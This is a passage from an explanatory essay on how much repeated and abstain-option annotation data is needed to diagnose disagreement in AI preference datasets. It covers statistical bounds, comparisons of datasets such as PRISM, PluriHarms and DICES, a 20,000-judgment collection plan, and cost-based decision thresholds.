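Saravanan and colleagues calculate how much data would guarantee the right action for every item. Their rule compares an item's persistent disagreement τ and no-preference share α with two thresholds. Let Γ be the margin, meaning the smallest distance between any true value and its threshold. Let Q be the number of items and δ the acceptable chance of getting any of them wrong. Each item then needs at most

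$$n_R = \frac{32}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_B = \frac{128}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}, \qquad n_A = \frac{2}{\Gamma^2}\ln\frac{6Q}{\delta}$$

where n_R is the number of repeat pairs, n_B the number of single forced votes and n_A the number of votes with an abstain option. With a margin of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, one item needs about 15,300 repeat pairs, 61,300 single votes and 960 votes with abstention. For 1,000 items, the logarithm raises the number of repeat pairs only to about 37,400 per item, but that makes 37 million in total.

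No developer will collect this much data or needs to, because the formulas give worst-case bounds that hold for any population. The bounds rest on Hoeffding's inequality, which assumes only that each answer lies between fixed limits and does not account for how much the answers vary. The proof also requires each estimate to be within half the margin of the truth, although any error smaller than the full margin would leave the estimate on the correct side of its threshold. Relaxing that requirement to the full margin alone cuts all three numbers by a factor of four.

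An ordinary survey calculation gives a much smaller figure. Suppose annotators contradict themselves on 18% of repeats, as in the camps with slips. To estimate that rate to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, a developer needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.18 \times 0.82}{0.05^2} \approx 230$$

repeat pairs. Since τ is twice the gap between two disagreement rates, an error of 5 points in this rate shifts τ by 0.1. If the developer must also estimate the disagreement between different annotators from the same pairs, the number rises to about 300.

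A single item would need roughly as many pairs as a whole class of similar items, with each pair from a different person. Pooling lets the developer collect the pairs as one or two repeats on each of 150 similar items, but the result is an average for the class. It could show that disagreement about older relatives' care is mostly stable, but not that disagreement about any one dilemma is. An average τ of 0.4 could mean that every item has a τ of 0.4, or that half have 0.8 and the other half have zero.

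A few repeats can settle an extreme case. If ten people answer the care-home question twice and none changes sides, the population is very unlikely to consist of waverers, because waverers would produce this result only 0.4% of the time. But camps whose members sometimes slip would produce it 14% of the time, so ten repeats can't show whether the minority is free of slips.

Repeats from the same person aren't fully independent, because some people waver more than others. If each person repeats ten items and the correlation between their results is 0.1, the required number of repeats grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, to about 430. Existing retests are far smaller. The study by Qiu and colleagues has 24 repeats for overall similarity, which gives a margin of error of about 19 points either way. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* has 75, which gives about 11. Allowing for the correlation would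 widen both margins.

The other complication is that the simplest estimate of τ is biased when items have few votes. It subtracts the square of the estimated average lean, and chance inflates that square. Saravanan and colleagues show that the estimate is too low by (1 − μ²)/n_B on average. With five votes on the care-home question, the bias is 0.17, so a true τ of 0.48 would be estimated as about 0.31. Pooling thousands of items doesn't remove the bias, because it has the same direction in all of them. The paper's correction is equivalent to measuring how often two different annotators agree on the same item, which a developer can do directly.

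### A test of the decision rule

Saravanan and colleagues' simulation of the rule shows what happens with less data than the bounds require. Both thresholds were 0.15, and the 360 items came in three kinds:

| Right action | τ | α |
|---|---|---|
| Treat as noise | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Personalise | 0.35 | 0.02 |
| Ask further | 0.02 | 0.35 |

Each item had 512 single votes, plus 2 to 64 repeat pairs and the same number of votes with abstention. The three groups of items had the same values of μ, so only the repeats and abstentions could reveal the right action.

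The rule was reliable with both, but the items were easy because none had a τ or α within 0.13 of its threshold. To guarantee all 360 decisions at that margin, the bounds would require about 20,200 repeat pairs per item. In the simulation, far fewer pairs are still useful, but individual decisions remain uncertain. Under its assumptions, an evenly split noise item has about a one-in-four chance of crossing the threshold for τ with 16 repeat pairs, and about a one-in-six chance with 64. A developer who applied the rule to thousands of items would therefore personalise many that contain only noise.

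Under the rule, a developer checks α first, which Saravanan and colleagues call the conservative choice, but this order can delay attention to a real minority. If 20% of annotators have no preference and the rest divide into two firm camps, a developer who follows the rule will collect more feedback without being alerted to the camps. Reporting α and τ side by side can avoid this.

### What existing datasets can answer

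A developer may be able to reuse existing data, depending on what it records. *The PRISM Alignment Project* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and scored the responses. A pseudonymous ID links each score to a detailed profile of the annotator. Participants also rated which attributes mattered when they chose their favourite response. But they wrote their own prompts, so few people judged the same item. This makes PRISM poor for measuring how a population divides over one pair of responses, though it is good for studying what one person rewards across a conversation.

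PluriHarms has the opposite strength because every annotator rated every prompt, though only once. Li and colleagues collected ratings of prompts rather than responses, partly to get more from each annotator. The dataset therefore shows how people disagree about harmful requests, but it doesn't directly show which of two responses they prefer.

According to Kirk and colleagues, the chatbot-safety dataset DICES includes rater IDs and basic demographics. One version has 70 raters per conversation from the US and India, and the other has 120 from a US sample balanced by gender, ethnicity and age. Both have enough raters to reveal a sizeable minority on a single conversation.

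Deciding what data to release matters as much as deciding what to collect. HelpSteer2 originally released only the average of five annotators' scores, and *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) reports that an update added the individual annotations. An average of 3 out of 5 could come from five scores of 3, or from two 1s, one 3 and two 5s. Individual scores at least let an analyst see the split, as do the individual votes in MultiPref.

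Two datasets from 2026 include deliberate repeats. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* also collected optional notes, and it kept 821 judgments from 87 people after exclusions. Participants judged answers to their own questions, so no item has votes from two people and τ can't be calculated. *RobotEQ 3.0* asks people to choose suitable actions for a robot. It picks 20 of its 1,800 scenarios at random and repeats the same 20 for every participant. Each of those scenarios gets one repeat per participant, which can be enough to study it separately.

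| Dataset | Useful features | Questions it can help answer |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | Annotator IDs, profiles, attributes behind choices, accidental repeats | What does this person reward? Do their scores vary for the same response? |
| PluriHarms | 100 ratings per prompt from the same people, with their traits | Who differs from whom about harm, and on which prompts? |
| DICES | Rater IDs, demographics, 70 or 120 raters per conversation | How large is a minority, and does it follow group lines? |
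| HelpSteer2 (updated) and MultiPref | Several individual votes per item | Does an average or majority label hide a split? |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Ties, optional notes, 75 repeats | How often do people pick the same side again, or neither side? |
| *RobotEQ 3.0* | The same 20 repeats for everyone | Is disagreement about these 20 scenarios stable? |

*RobotEQ 3.0* uses its repeats to give more consistent participants more weight in the overall results. This reduces the influence of careless people, but 20 scenarios are a small sample for judging a person's reliability. Someone who answers inconsistently only on hard scenarios also loses influence on the easy ones. Analysing the repeats scenario by scenario is better for diagnosing disagreement.

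None of these datasets is well suited to answering the whole question about the thirty dissenters. Ghafouri and colleagues chose PRISM and PluriHarms because more widely used preference datasets lack the repeated items, reworded versions or timing information that consistency checks need. Someone who wants to separate slips, indecision, false beliefs and values in preference data will usually have to collect some new answers.

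### A plan for 20,000 judgments

Suppose a developer can pay for 20,000 judgments and wants to study four classes of item: facts, style, safety and value dilemmas. The main trade-off is between more items and more answers per item. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cites a result that, under particular assumptions about binary comparisons, labelling new items can be better than relabelling old ones if the budget is large enough. This suits some evaluations, but with only one vote on each of 20,000 items, the developer would learn almost nothing about why people disagree. The plan below divides the budget between a small core of items that everyone judges and a broader set.

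| Part | Judgments | Task for each of 200 annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Core set, first round | 4,000 | Judge the same 20 pairs, five from each class |
| Core set, second round | 4,000 | Judge all 20 again |
| Broad set, first round | 8,000 | Judge 40 of 800 other pairs, so that each pair gets ten votes |
| Broad set, second round | 2,000 | Judge 10 of those 40 again |
| Explanations | 2,000 | Write two or three short explanations |

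The last row assumes that an explanation takes as long as four judgments, so the budget covers 500 of them.

In both rounds, the form should show the two responses in random order and offer "equally good" and "I can't compare these" as well as A and B. This removes the need for separate samples of forced votes. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if the analyst scores A as +1, B as −1 and both other answers as 0, the covariance between a person's two answers is still τ. The same answers also give μ and α, and show whether the same people abstain each time.

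Half of the annotators should return after one week and the other half after four. If annotators in the four-week group contradict their earlier labels more often, the estimate of τ depends on the delay.

With 200 repeats per core pair, the developer can estimate τ to within about 0.12 if the population resembles the camps with slips, and α to within 7 percentage points. With 500 repeats per class in the broad set, the developer can estimate an 18% self-contradiction rate to within about 4 points, and the average τ to within about 0.1. Each pair in the broad set has only ten votes and two or three repeats. If seven of the ten votes are for A, the margin of error is 28 points, so the developer shouldn't draw conclusions about that pair.

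The plan uses 200 people because votes from a few very active annotators would look more informative than they are. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) studied how many raters per item make a statistical test reliable. When the analysis accounted for each rater's behaviour across items, the best number of raters per item for one measure rose from 40 to 100 on DICES and from 9 to 20 on a toxicity dataset.

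*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests assigning more annotators to items likely to divide people and fewer to items with strong consensus. Its models predict the amount of disagreement moderately well, but they often underestimate opposition on items where people take opposite sides. A developer could therefore choose half of the 800 pairs in the broad set with such a model and the other half at random. The random half catches conflicts that the model misses and lets the developer estimate how common each kind of disagreement is. Selecting only for likely disagreement would bias that estimate. An average over PluriHarms, for example, overstates how contested ordinary prompts are, because Li and colleagues aimed to take 64% of their prompts from the three middle levels of an eleven-level harm scale.

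The developer should ask for explanations from people who gave the same answer to a core pair twice. For each pair, the developer could ask 15 people from the stable minority and, because the majority may also hold a false belief, 10 from the stable majority, where there are that many. In the camps-with-slips case, about 42 of the 200 annotators would choose B both times, which is enough. The requests should come after all the repeats, since annotators may start changing their answers if they notice that repeating one leads to extra writing.

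If none of the 15 minority explanations for a pair mentions a false belief, up to about 18% of the stable minority could still hold one. If six of them mention the same false belief about the law, the developer has good reason to run a follow-up that corrects that belief for a random half of the annotators.

### Setting thresholds when mistakes have different costs

A threshold of 0.15 has no special meaning. It should depend on how bad it is to erase a principled minority judgment compared with keeping an error. Let p be the probability that a vote is principled. Keeping the vote is the better choice when

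$$p > \frac{c_{\text{keep}}}{c_{\text{keep}} + c_{\text{erase}}}$$

where c_keep is the cost of keeping an error and c_erase the cost of erasing a principled judgment. If erasing is four times as bad, the developer should keep any vote with more than a 20% chance of being principled. If keeping an error is four times as bad, as it might be for medical facts, the threshold is 80%.

In the camps with slips, the chance that someone favours B is 75% after one vote for B, 96% after two and 25% after one vote each way. Suppose the explanations show that only 40% of the people who favour B have a principled reason, and the others misread the task, believe something false or choose by response length. The chance that B is a principled choice is then 30%, 39% and 10% in the three cases. With a 20% threshold, the developer would keep the vote of someone who chose B once or twice, but not that of someone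 who changed sides. With a 50% threshold, the developer would discard all these votes, including those of the ten people in a hundred who have good reasons. The developer should collect more explanations before discarding anything, because reading one person's reasons can change p much more than another repeat.

The same reasoning applies to whole items. Suppose that a τ above 0.15 would justify personalising, that ignoring a real division is four times as bad as personalising without need, and that all values of τ seemed about equally likely beforehand. The developer should then personalise if the chance that τ exceeds 0.15 is more than 20%. For a core pair with 200 repeats, that corresponds to an estimate above about 0.10. If personalising without need is instead four times as bad as ignoring a real division, the cut-off is about 0.20.

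For an item with only ten repeats, the first cut-off would be about −0.08. The developer would personalise even if the estimate were zero, so the decision would depend mostly on the assumed losses. It would be more honest to set a policy for the whole class and to state openly that it is a policy.

### Whether the checks cost too much

Repeats and explanations use 40% of the budget in this plan, or 8,000 judgments. Those judgments could instead cover 800 more pairs with ten votes each, which might improve a reward model more. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that full diagnostic coverage is expensive and recommend small sets of repeated items. The case for diagnostics also has a serious gap because, as they say, nobody yet knows how much diagnosis is enough to improve data quality, or whether filtering and weighting annotators on this basis makes reward models better.

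The number of repeats needed to estimate an average for one class doesn't grow with the dataset. For a developer with a million votes, 500 repeats in each of four classes would add 0.2% more votes. The developer will need more repeats to get separate estimates for many languages, communities or kinds of prompt, since each needs its own few hundred.

The cost is also modest. Kirk and colleagues paid participants £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average, or about £16,000 for 1,500 people. At the same rate, 20,000 judgments would cost £3,000 if each took a minute and £9,000 if each took three, excluding platform fees and the researchers' time.

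A developer who wants to know how often annotators contradict themselves has to ask some of them the same questions twice, rather than screen them by background. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioural variables explained little or none of the variation in how inconsistent people were.

It costs almost nothing to keep pseudonymous annotator IDs, record every vote, randomise the order of responses and add buttons for ties and incomparable pairs, and all of these are useful. Repeats and explanations are worth paying for when their results could change what the developer does. For example, a few hundred repeats are worth the money if the developer might personalise the model, rewrite the instructions or discard a fifth of the labels, because the results would inform that choice. Knowing τ won't help the minority if the developer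 will train one model on the majority's answer whatever the cause of the disagreement.
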